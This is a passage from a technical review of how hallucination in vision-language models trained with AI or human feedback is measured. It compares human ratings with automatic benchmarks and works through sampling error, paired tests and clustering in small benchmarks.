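One reason for the difference is that people count every kind of error. *RLAIF-V* has no breakdown by type, but *RLHF-V* has one for a model trained on human corrections. Its base model was Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, and the training also included ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of short questions about photographs. Converted into answers out of 146, the results are:

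| Answers with | Muffin | Muffin after VQAv2 only | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object error | 49 | 50 | 32 |
| A position error | 24 | 25 | 11 |
| A number error | 38 | 25 | 21 |
| Any error | 109 | 95 | 81 |

Of RLHF-V's 81 hallucinated answers, 49 have no object error, so fixing every error that Object HalBench measures would still leave most of these answers hallucinated. Human raters found that object hallucinations fell by only 35%, whereas the Object HalBench rate fell by 76%. The two tests use different prompts, and people also catch false objects outside COCO's 80 categories. Half of the total improvement came from the VQAv2 stage, before any preference training. Without a similar control, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of other changes.

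### Human and automatic rankings

An earlier section ranked eight feedback-trained models by their scores on Object HalBench and on AMBER, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. The human scores in *RLAIF-V* show which ranking is closer to people's judgment. Here $d$ is the difference between a model's human rank and its benchmark rank.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, human raters (%) | Human rank | Object HalBench rank | $d^2$ | AMBER accuracy rank | $d^2$ |
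|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 12B | 35.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 44.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| HA-DPO | 53.4 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Silkie | 54.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AMP-MEG | 54.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| RLHF-V | 55.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| POVID | 67.8 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The squares sum to 30 and 78, which gives

$$\rho_{\text{Object HalBench}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{504} = 0.64, \qquad \rho_{\text{AMBER}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 78}{504} = 0.07$$

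The four models in the middle gave 78, 79, 80 and 81 hallucinated answers, so their order means little. Treating them as tied changes the correlations to 0.82 and 0.01.

These models started from different bases, and some of the human scores date from 2023. Seven methods in the same table avoid both problems because they all start from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Of these, only RLAIF-V uses a labeler. CCA-LLaVA changes how the model attends to different parts of the image.

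| Method | Fall on Object HalBench (points) | Rise in AMBER accuracy (points) | Fall according to human raters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 44.0 | 3.3 | 22.6 |
| HA-DPO | 14.6 | 1.7 | 13.7 |
| OPERA | 9.4 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| *Less is More* | 14.2 | −1.1 | 3.4 |
| VCD | 5.7 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| POVID | 6.4 | 9.4 | −0.7 |
| CCA-LLaVA | 7.8 | 4.2 | −1.4 |

Gains in human ratings have a rank correlation of 0.82 with gains on Object HalBench and −0.27 with gains on AMBER. POVID and CCA-LLaVA have the two largest AMBER gains, yet people found slightly more hallucinated answers after training than before. Some other papers report almost no AMBER gain for POVID, which would agree with the human raters. But using a gain of 0.2 points for POVID raises the AMBER correlation to only about 0.1.

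Object HalBench has an advantage in this comparison because 50 of the 146 human-rated prompts come from it. MHumanEval also has no yes/no questions like AMBER's. The comparison therefore supports only a narrow conclusion about free-text answers. A large fall on Object HalBench usually comes with a real but smaller fall in errors that people notice, and a fall of less than ten points may come with no noticeable improvement.

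Object HalBench also stops being informative once its rate is very low. When the 12B model used its own DPO reward to choose the best of 16 answers, its Object HalBench rate stayed at 4.5%, but the hallucination rate in human ratings fell from 35.6% to 29.5%, or nine fewer hallucinated answers.

### Human scores and shorter answers

On MHumanEval, people found hallucinations in 44.5% of the trained 7B model's answers and 53.4% of those from its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The 7B model therefore looks more reliable than its labeler, but MHumanEval's hallucination rate, like CHAIRs, favors models that say less. On RefoMB's 99 development questions, the labeler has a higher overall win rate, which includes helpfulness, at 35.4% compared with 22.5% for the 7B model.

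Yu and colleagues saw a related pattern when they compared RLHF-V with GPT-4V. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer, and its errors clustered in fewer answers. The worst 46% of GPT-4V's hallucinated answers contained 75% of its false passages, while the worst 65% of RLHF-V's contained the same share. Neither difference shows up when each answer is marked only as hallucinated or not.

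Using human raters therefore doesn't solve the coverage problem. On COCO photographs, the trained 7B model names about a third fewer kinds of object than its base model. Nobody has measured how much of the human-rated improvement comes from such omissions. Omissions probably matter less for the 96 questions, which often ask about one thing, than for the 50 descriptions.

### Human checks of the training pairs

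People can also check the labels a model learns from. Yu and colleagues asked evaluators whether the preferred answer in a pair was at least as good as the rejected one, then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs from each source.

| Source of the pairs | Human agreement (%) | Object HalBench after training (%) | AMBER accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |
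| GPT-4V ratings (VLFeedback, the data behind Silkie) | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |
| Claim by claim, OmniLMM-12B | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| Whole answers, without splitting into claims | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |

This is a lenient test because it accepts ties. Suppose evaluators see no difference in a share $t$ of the pairs, and the labeler picks the better answer in a share $q$ of the rest. The agreement rate is then

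$$A = t + (1-t)\,q$$

A labeler that guessed at random would have $q = 0.5$. If a third of the pairs were ties, it would reach 66.7% agreement, the same as the method that scores whole answers. That method may therefore have been unable to tell better answers from worse ones, which would explain why training on its pairs left the Object HalBench rate almost where it started (54.5%). With the same share of ties, 96.7% agreement would mean that the claim-by-claim labeler was right on 95% of the pairs with a visible difference. Its labels are therefore probably good, but their exact accuracy depends on the share of ties, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

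Evaluators may also have judged as few as 30 pairs per source. Four of the five reported rates, including 83.3% for scoring by the share of rejected claims, are exact multiples of one-thirtieth (29, 27, 25 and 20 out of 30).

Labels that human evaluators agree with more often don't always make better training data. Evaluators accepted GPT-4V's labels slightly more often than OmniLMM-12B's, but training on OmniLMM-12B's labels produced the better model on both benchmarks. In another test, Yu and colleagues replaced the preferred answers with ones that people had corrected. This made the labels more accurate, but the trained model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 25.7%, compared with 10.1% using the original answers. They suspect that the corrected answers differed in style from the model's own, which gave the model an easier pattern to learn.

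Agreement also doesn't show whether a pair trains the model to leave things out, because an evaluator who looks only for hallucinations would choose kitchen caption C over caption B, as RLAIF-V's labeler would.

In one case, both label agreement and human ratings of the trained model are available. Counting rejected claims instead of using their share raised label agreement from 83.3% to 96.7%, and the trained model's human-rated hallucination rate was 41.8% instead of 53.4%. The published 7B model has a slightly higher human-rated rate, 44.5%, despite its lower Object HalBench rate (10.5% against 13.3%). The difference between 41.8% and 44.5% is only four answers, but it gives no sign that the published model's 2.8-point advantage on Object HalBench benefited readers.

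### Human evaluation since 2025

Most papers on text generation don't use human raters. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found human evaluation in about 20% of the papers it surveyed, and in a declining share of those on long-form text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) found that papers from 2025 were about 14% less likely to include human evaluation than the study's baseline, after adjusting for factors such as task and venue. Papers that used a language model as a judge were also more likely to include human ratings, so language-model judges don't seem to have caused the decline.

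Work on hallucination in vision-language models also often relies on automatic scores. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains LLaVA-1.5 on pairs selected by a hallucination-detection reward and evaluates it on Object HalBench, AMBER, POPE and MM-Vet. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* used GPT-4o to check 500 of its preference pairs, whereas Yu and colleagues used people for this kind of check.

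One exception is *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025), which trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on the human corrections from RLHF-V. Its method adds three terms to DPO. One compares the intact image with a noisy copy, one gives extra weight to the passages that people corrected, and one compares, token by token, how far the model has drifted from the reference model on the two answers. On Object HalBench, standard DPO lowered the rate of false objects in descriptions from 14.1% to 11.0%, and CHiP lowered it to 4.9%. CHiP's advantage on short questions was modest. When experts compared the two trained models' answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, they saw no difference on 61, preferred CHiP on 23 and preferred standard DPO on 12.

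*MCM-DPO* (2025) trains models to write alt text, the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. People preferred its output to standard DPO's in 39% of comparisons and preferred standard DPO's in 10%. They judged overall preference, so the result doesn't show how many errors each model made. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that human evaluators found less hallucination with its method, which penalizes DPO for making answers more likely when the image is absent. Chen and Li trained mainly on human corrections from RLHF-V.

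These three studies compare training methods or use human feedback, so *RLAIF-V* remains the main source of human ratings of models before and after training on AI feedback. Its base models date from 2023 and 2024.

### Errors that people miss

Human raters also make mistakes, and training a model may change how many they make. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected false statements about images and gave five people up to 20 seconds to judge each one. They call an error obvious if at least four of the five caught it, and elusive if at most two did, or if three did but typically took more than 12 seconds. For example, calling a cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error, while calling a boat "wooden" can be an elusive one because the photograph may not show what the boat is made of.

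Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching a reference reduced LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's rate of mistakes on questions about obvious errors by 58%, from 46.6% to 19.4%. On questions about elusive errors, the rate fell by only 36%, from 67.3% to 43.2%. The mistakes that remain after such training are therefore more likely to be the kind that people overlook.

In a separate test, ten people judged 100 hallucinated sentences from each version of the model without knowing which version wrote them. They detected 70% of the untrained model's hallucinations. Pang and colleagues also trained a version with larger penalties for errors on questions that people find hard, and its hallucinations were easier to detect than the untrained model's. The rewards came from reference answers, so neither result directly concerns AI feedback.

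The same effect could inflate RLAIF-V's human-rated gain. Suppose raters caught 70% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated answers before training and never flagged a correct one. If the true hallucination rate had stayed the same, they would have caught only 46% after training ($70 \times 44.5/67.1$). Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gain.

### What a better spot-check would measure

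A sound test with human raters would use new photographs. Developers have compared methods on MHumanEval's two source benchmarks for years, and MHumanEval's 50 description prompts use COCO photographs, which closely resemble LLaVA's training data. The base and trained models should answer the same prompts with the same settings, and raters should see the answers in random order without the models' names.

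Raters also need fixed units to judge. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), three people marked the false passages in each of 20,000 answers, most from newer models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. One model, asked in French what a black sheep was doing, answered that it was grazing. All three marked this as an invention, but one marked four passages, another two, and the third the whole answer. A count of marked passages would give four, two or one errors for the same mistake.

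Splitting each answer into claims before rating, as RLAIF-V does for its labeler, removes this problem. Raters can then mark each claim as true, false or impossible to tell. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), which collects human labels for each caption sentence, drew on a scheme with these three options. It also replaced annotators who failed regular quality checks, because the newest models' errors are often hard to spot at first glance.

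Recording the type of each error would show whether a gain extends beyond objects. The 211 annotators for *ZINA*, a system that finds and corrects hallucinations, marked each wrong word as one of six types: object, attribute, number, spatial relation, text in the image, or named person or place.

All three projects record only what is false in an answer. To count omissions as well, someone who hasn't seen the answers could first list the main things in each photograph. For the kitchen, the list might be the woman at the table, the bowl, the cup, the sleeping cat, the oven and the sink.

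| Caption | Hallucinated, by MHumanEval's rule | False claims | Listed items mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| B | yes | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| C | no | 0 | 1 of 6 |

MHumanEval's rule gives A and B the same rating and ranks C first. The other two columns show that B is better than A on both measures and that C avoids errors by leaving out almost everything.

The results would be easier to interpret if raters also judged some sentences that the organizers know to be true or false, which would show how many errors the raters miss and how many correct claims they reject. Raters could also judge a third set of answers, made up of the base model's descriptions cut short to match the trained model's coverage. If they found as few false claims in those as in the trained model's descriptions, training would have improved the descriptions no more than stopping early could.

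## Sampling error in small hallucination benchmarks

The human ratings of RLAIF-V come from 146 answers per model, and MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions. On tests this small, one model can beat another by several points just because the questions happened to suit it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The benchmark score is an estimate of the model's score on the whole pool, which is the score that matters. MMHal-Bench's questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, so its pool consists of hard questions.

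### The margin of error on 96 questions

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's $n$ answers contains a hallucination, and that the answers are independent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate on the whole pool, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

After RLAIF-V training, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 31 of its 96 answers on MMHal-Bench, or 32.3%, according to GPT-4. Each answer changes the rate by about one percentage point, and the standard error is 4.8 points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 9.4 points, to either side of the measured rate, so it runs from roughly 23% to 42%.

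The difference between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores vary:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

For the 7B model, the fall from 63.5% to 32.3% has an interval of 18 to 45 points, well above zero. For the 12B model, the fall from 36.5% to 32.3% is a difference of four answers, with an interval of −9 to 18 points. MMHal-Bench therefore gives almost no information about whether RLAIF-V helped the larger model.

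These intervals are slightly too narrow for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays accurate when there are few answers. For the trained 7B model, the Wilson interval is 24 to 42%, almost the same as the usual interval.

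The choice of formula matters more when a paper splits a small benchmark into parts. If a model makes no errors on MMHal-Bench's twelve counting questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 24%.

### Two claims based on 146 human-rated answers

The same calculation can test two claims that Yu and colleagues base on MHumanEval, their human-rated test. One is that RLAIF-V reduced the 7B model's hallucinations. The other, which also appears in their paper's title, is that the 12B model became more trustworthy than GPT-4V.

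| Comparison | Hallucinated answers out of 146 | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after RLAIF-V | 98 and 65 | 22.6 | 12 to 34 |
| GPT-4V and RLAIF-V 12B | 67 and 52 | 10.3 | −1 to 21 |
| GPT-4V and RLAIF-V 12B, best of 16 answers | 67 and 43 | 16.4 | 5 to 27 |

The 7B model's drop is about four standard errors. If training had made no difference, a drop this large would appear less than once in 10,000 tries.

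The 12B model's lead over GPT-4V is much less certain. If the two models were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap of at least 15 answers in either direction about 7% of the time. The lead is probably real, but it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The lead becomes clear when the 12B model chooses the best of 16 answers by its own reward, but GPT-4V's score involves no such selection.

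Other benchmarks give mixed support. On Object HalBench, false objects appear in 4.5% of the 12B model's descriptions and 13.6% of GPT-4V's. The interval for the difference is about 5 to 14 points. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4V is ahead by four answers. On RefoMB, where 50% means a draw with GPT-4V, the 12B model wins 54.8% of the 261 test questions and 58.1% of the 99 development questions. Each result's interval includes 50%. The combined win rate is 55.7%, with an interval of about 51 to 61%, or slightly wider after allowing for the three questions per image.

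So the 12B model clearly names fewer false COCO objects than GPT-4V, but it has not been shown to hallucinate less overall. GPT-4V's human ratings also probably come from an earlier rating session, as discussed in the previous section. The intervals don't account for that problem, and adding more questions would not fix it.

### Comparing models on the same questions

The intervals above were calculated as if the two sets of answers were unrelated, but both models answered the same 146 prompts. Both models tend to fail on hard prompts, and a prompt that both fail doesn't show which is better. A paired test therefore uses only the prompts where the two verdicts differ.

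Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only GPT-4V hallucinated and $c$ the number on which only the 12B model did. McNemar's test calculates

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Yu and colleagues' published totals fix $b - c$ at 15, but they don't reveal $b + c$. Here are two sets of invented counts that both match the totals:

| | Verdicts often agree | Verdicts are unrelated |
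|---|---|---|
| Both models hallucinate | 42 | 24 |
| Only GPT-4V hallucinates ($b$) | 25 | 43 |
| Only the 12B model hallucinates ($c$) | 10 | 28 |
| Neither hallucinates | 69 | 51 |
| $z$ | $15/\sqrt{35} = 2.5$ | $15/\sqrt{71} = 1.8$ |
| 95% interval for the lead (points) | 2.5 to 18.0 | −0.9 to 21.5 |

The lead is significant only in the first case. A gap of 15 is significant if the raters' verdicts on the two models differ on no more than 57 prompts, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 between the models' errors. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, so the lead over GPT-4V could well pass a paired test. The raters' verdicts on individual answers would show whether it does.

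Pairing can narrow an interval a great deal. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee compared RLAIF-V with the base model shifted to the same yes-rate on POPE. The two give nearly all the same answers. On the random version, RLAIF-V's accuracy was 0.12 points lower, with a paired interval of −0.53 to 0.24. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen the interval to about 1.9 points on either side, too wide to show that the models perform almost identically.

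### Several questions about one photograph

POPE has 9,000 questions, but at most 6,000 are different, because its three versions share the same 1,500 "yes" questions. They also share their photographs. A model that always picks its most probable answer gives the same reply each time, so repeating a question adds no information. In Neuhaus and Hein's counts, InternVL2.5-26B correctly answers "yes" to exactly 1,402 of the shared questions in each version.

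The repeats matter because models make most of their errors on the "yes" questions. By Lee's figures, LLaVA-1.5-7B without AI-feedback training answers correctly for 79% of present objects and about 95% of absent ones. If all 9,000 answers were independent, its average accuracy would have a margin of error of 0.7 points. Counting each "yes" question only once raises that margin to 1.1 points.

Even the 6,000 different questions are not fully independent, because each photograph supplies twelve of them, and a dark or cluttered photograph can make all twelve harder. Statisticians call such a group of related questions a cluster. If each cluster has $m$ questions, and the correlation between results within a cluster is $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by the design effect:

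$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{deff}}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. One version of POPE has 3,000 questions, six per photograph. If $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.5 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2,000.

Clustering can greatly increase sampling error. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the simple one that ignores clustering. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, built tests of 100 school mathematics problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across tests. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score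 only about half the time.

Qiu also checked how well the formula predicts this effect. With $\rho = 0.74$ for the mathematics templates, it predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but the real factor was 3.5. The formula ignored the fact that the supply of templates was limited, which had made the 100-template tests unusually stable. For programming tasks that merely came from the same software project, $\rho$ was only about 0.04. Applied to the hallucination benchmarks, the two values give very different results:

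| Benchmark | Questions | Questions per photograph | Effective number, $\rho = 0.04$ | Effective number, $\rho = 0.74$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, one version | 3,000 | 6 | 2,500 | 640 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | 14,216 | about 14 | 9,300 | 1,300 |

POPE's value is probably near the lower end, since its questions about a photograph concern different objects. It could even be negative for accuracy. A photograph that makes a model more likely to say "yes" raises its accuracy on objects that are present and lowers it on those that are absent, so the two effects partly cancel. AMBER is less balanced, but the 7B model's 3.3-point gain there has a margin of error of 1.2 points with the low value and 3.3 with the high one, so only extreme clustering would put the gain in doubt.

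Lee avoids guessing $\rho$ by using a bootstrap. He draws photographs at random from the test set, with replacement, until he has a new set of the original size, then recalculates the difference between the two models. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Drawing whole photographs keeps questions about the same photograph together and compares both models on the same images. The method also works for CHAIRi, where the simple formula doesn't apply because one caption can contribute many object mentions.

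### Training runs, decoding and judges

These intervals measure only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. They can show that one released model is better than its base. Judging a training method also requires accounting for variation between training runs, because the order of the training examples and other random choices can change the result.

Nam and Jeong's five training runs of ViPSy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on MMVP's 150 image pairs. The standard error from the choice of pairs is about 3.7 points. Independent sources of error add as squares, so the total for a single run is

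$$\sqrt{1.9^2 + 3.7^2} = 4.2 \text{ points}$$

Repeating the training reduces only the variation between runs, which is the smaller of the two sources of error on a small benchmark. On a large benchmark, this variation can matter more. It was 0.7 points on MMStar, so two equally good methods with one run each could easily differ by almost two points.

A model that samples its words can answer the same question differently each time, which adds further randomness to its score. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the results. In his worked example, two answers per question instead of one reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words) just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behavior and can make the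 scores vary more between sets of questions.

Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable either. When Lee processed photographs in batches of 16 instead of 32, tiny rounding differences changed 65 of the base model's 500 captions. The model's CHAIRs rose from 47.2% to 48.4%, a difference of six captions. For CSR, the CHAIRi gain that remained at equal coverage had an interval of −0.03 to 2.75 points with the larger batches and 0.16 to 2.82 with the smaller ones. Batch size, which has no connection to hallucination, therefore changed whether the result was "significant", even though the evidence had barely changed. This is a good reason to read the whole interval and not only check whether it includes zero.

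The judge adds variation too. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) reduces this variation on MMHal-Bench by using one fixed version of the judge at temperature zero, which makes the verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. The GPT-4 version originally used as the benchmark's judge is no longer supported, so *SHIELD* (2025) rescored both its base model and its own method with a newer version.

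Differences in setup can change a score by more than many published gains. Yu and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 32.3% for the RLAIF-V 7B model on MMHal-Bench, whereas Zhang and colleagues list 38% from a later evaluation on the same questions.

### Choosing the best of many results

A 5% significance threshold allows one false alarm in twenty comparisons where there is no real difference. Over $k$ independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

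$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 23% for five comparisons and 40% for ten. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The human-rated fall for the 7B model is strong enough to survive a correction for several hundred.

Other results could be due to sampling error. Lee compared four trained models with base models matched on yes-rate, using three versions of POPE. Three of the twelve intervals just exclude zero, two favoring the trained model and one favoring the base. After a correction for twelve comparisons, all three would include zero. POVID's gain of 1.3 points on MMStar would also no longer be significant after a correction for the five models tested. Lee says the published intervals are not corrected this way.

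A related problem arises when researchers pick the best version of a model by its score on the test itself. The winner is usually both good and lucky, so its score is a little too good. Zhang and colleagues tried five strengths for their modified DPO loss. The hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench were 51, 50, 48, 51 and 49%, a range of about three answers, and they chose the version with 48%. That is 1.8 points below the average of the five, which is a rough estimate of how much luck could have improved the score.

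That is small compared with the 12-point advantage over standard DPO (60%) in the same experiment. But the unpaired interval for this advantage runs from about −2 to 26 points, so a paired test is needed to tell whether it is real. With RLAIF-V's training data instead, the rates were 38% for standard DPO and 37% for the paper's method, a difference of about one answer.

Choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting results on another removes this bias. Compagnoni and colleagues did so for CHAIR-DPO.

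### Which papers report intervals

Intervals are still rare in this literature. Of five papers, only Lee's (November 2026) reports them for most of its main comparisons, though five papers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field. The main results tables in *RLAIF-V* and in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper have none. Alqahtani and colleagues (November 2026) also report none, and they warn that their POPE differences of about 0.3 points don't establish a ranking. Jeong and colleagues calculate bootstrap intervals for some measurements inside their models but give none in their main table of benchmark scores.

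POVID's CHAIRi was 0.72 points better than the base model's, but the interval in Lee's paper runs from −0.70 to 2.04, so POVID's captions may not have improved.

Readers can often calculate an unpaired confidence interval from a published rate and the number of questions, but a paired one requires the result for each question. Miller recommends that papers report the number of questions and the standard error for each score and, for each comparison, the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. Publishing the result for each question would be even more useful, since anyone could then run the paired test.

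### How many questions a benchmark needs

Researchers can also calculate in advance how large a benchmark must be. The usual aim is to detect a real difference 80% of the time while keeping false alarms at 5%. For a difference $\delta$, Miller's formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ depends on the design. If the hallucination rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the answers are unpaired, $V = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$. For a paired test, $V = D - \delta^2$, where $D$ is the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ. Starting from a hallucination rate of 50%, the numbers are roughly as follows.

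| Fall to detect | Unpaired: questions per model | Paired, verdicts differ on 30% | Paired, verdicts differ on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 5,900 | 2,900 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 930 | 460 |
| 10 points | 385 | 230 | 110 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. If several questions share a photograph, that number must also be multiplied by the design effect. With 96 questions, MMHal-Bench can reliably detect only falls of about 20 points or more in an unpaired comparison, or 11 to 15 in a paired one. Many differences between training methods are much smaller.

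Gains are harder to detect in newer models, which hallucinate less and so have less room to improve. ViPSy training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Object HalBench rate from 9.0% to 7.6%. Detecting a drop of that size with an unpaired test would take around 6,000 descriptions per model. On AMBER's 1,004 captions, the gains for InternVL3.5-8B (7.3 points) and Kimi-VL (9.4) are well beyond what chance would produce, but those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (3.1) and mPLUG-Owl3-7B (0.5) are not. On HallusionBench, the four models gained between 1.2 and 3.8 points, and none of these gains is significant in an unpaired test. All four models improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, and a paired analysis of the same answers might confirm it.
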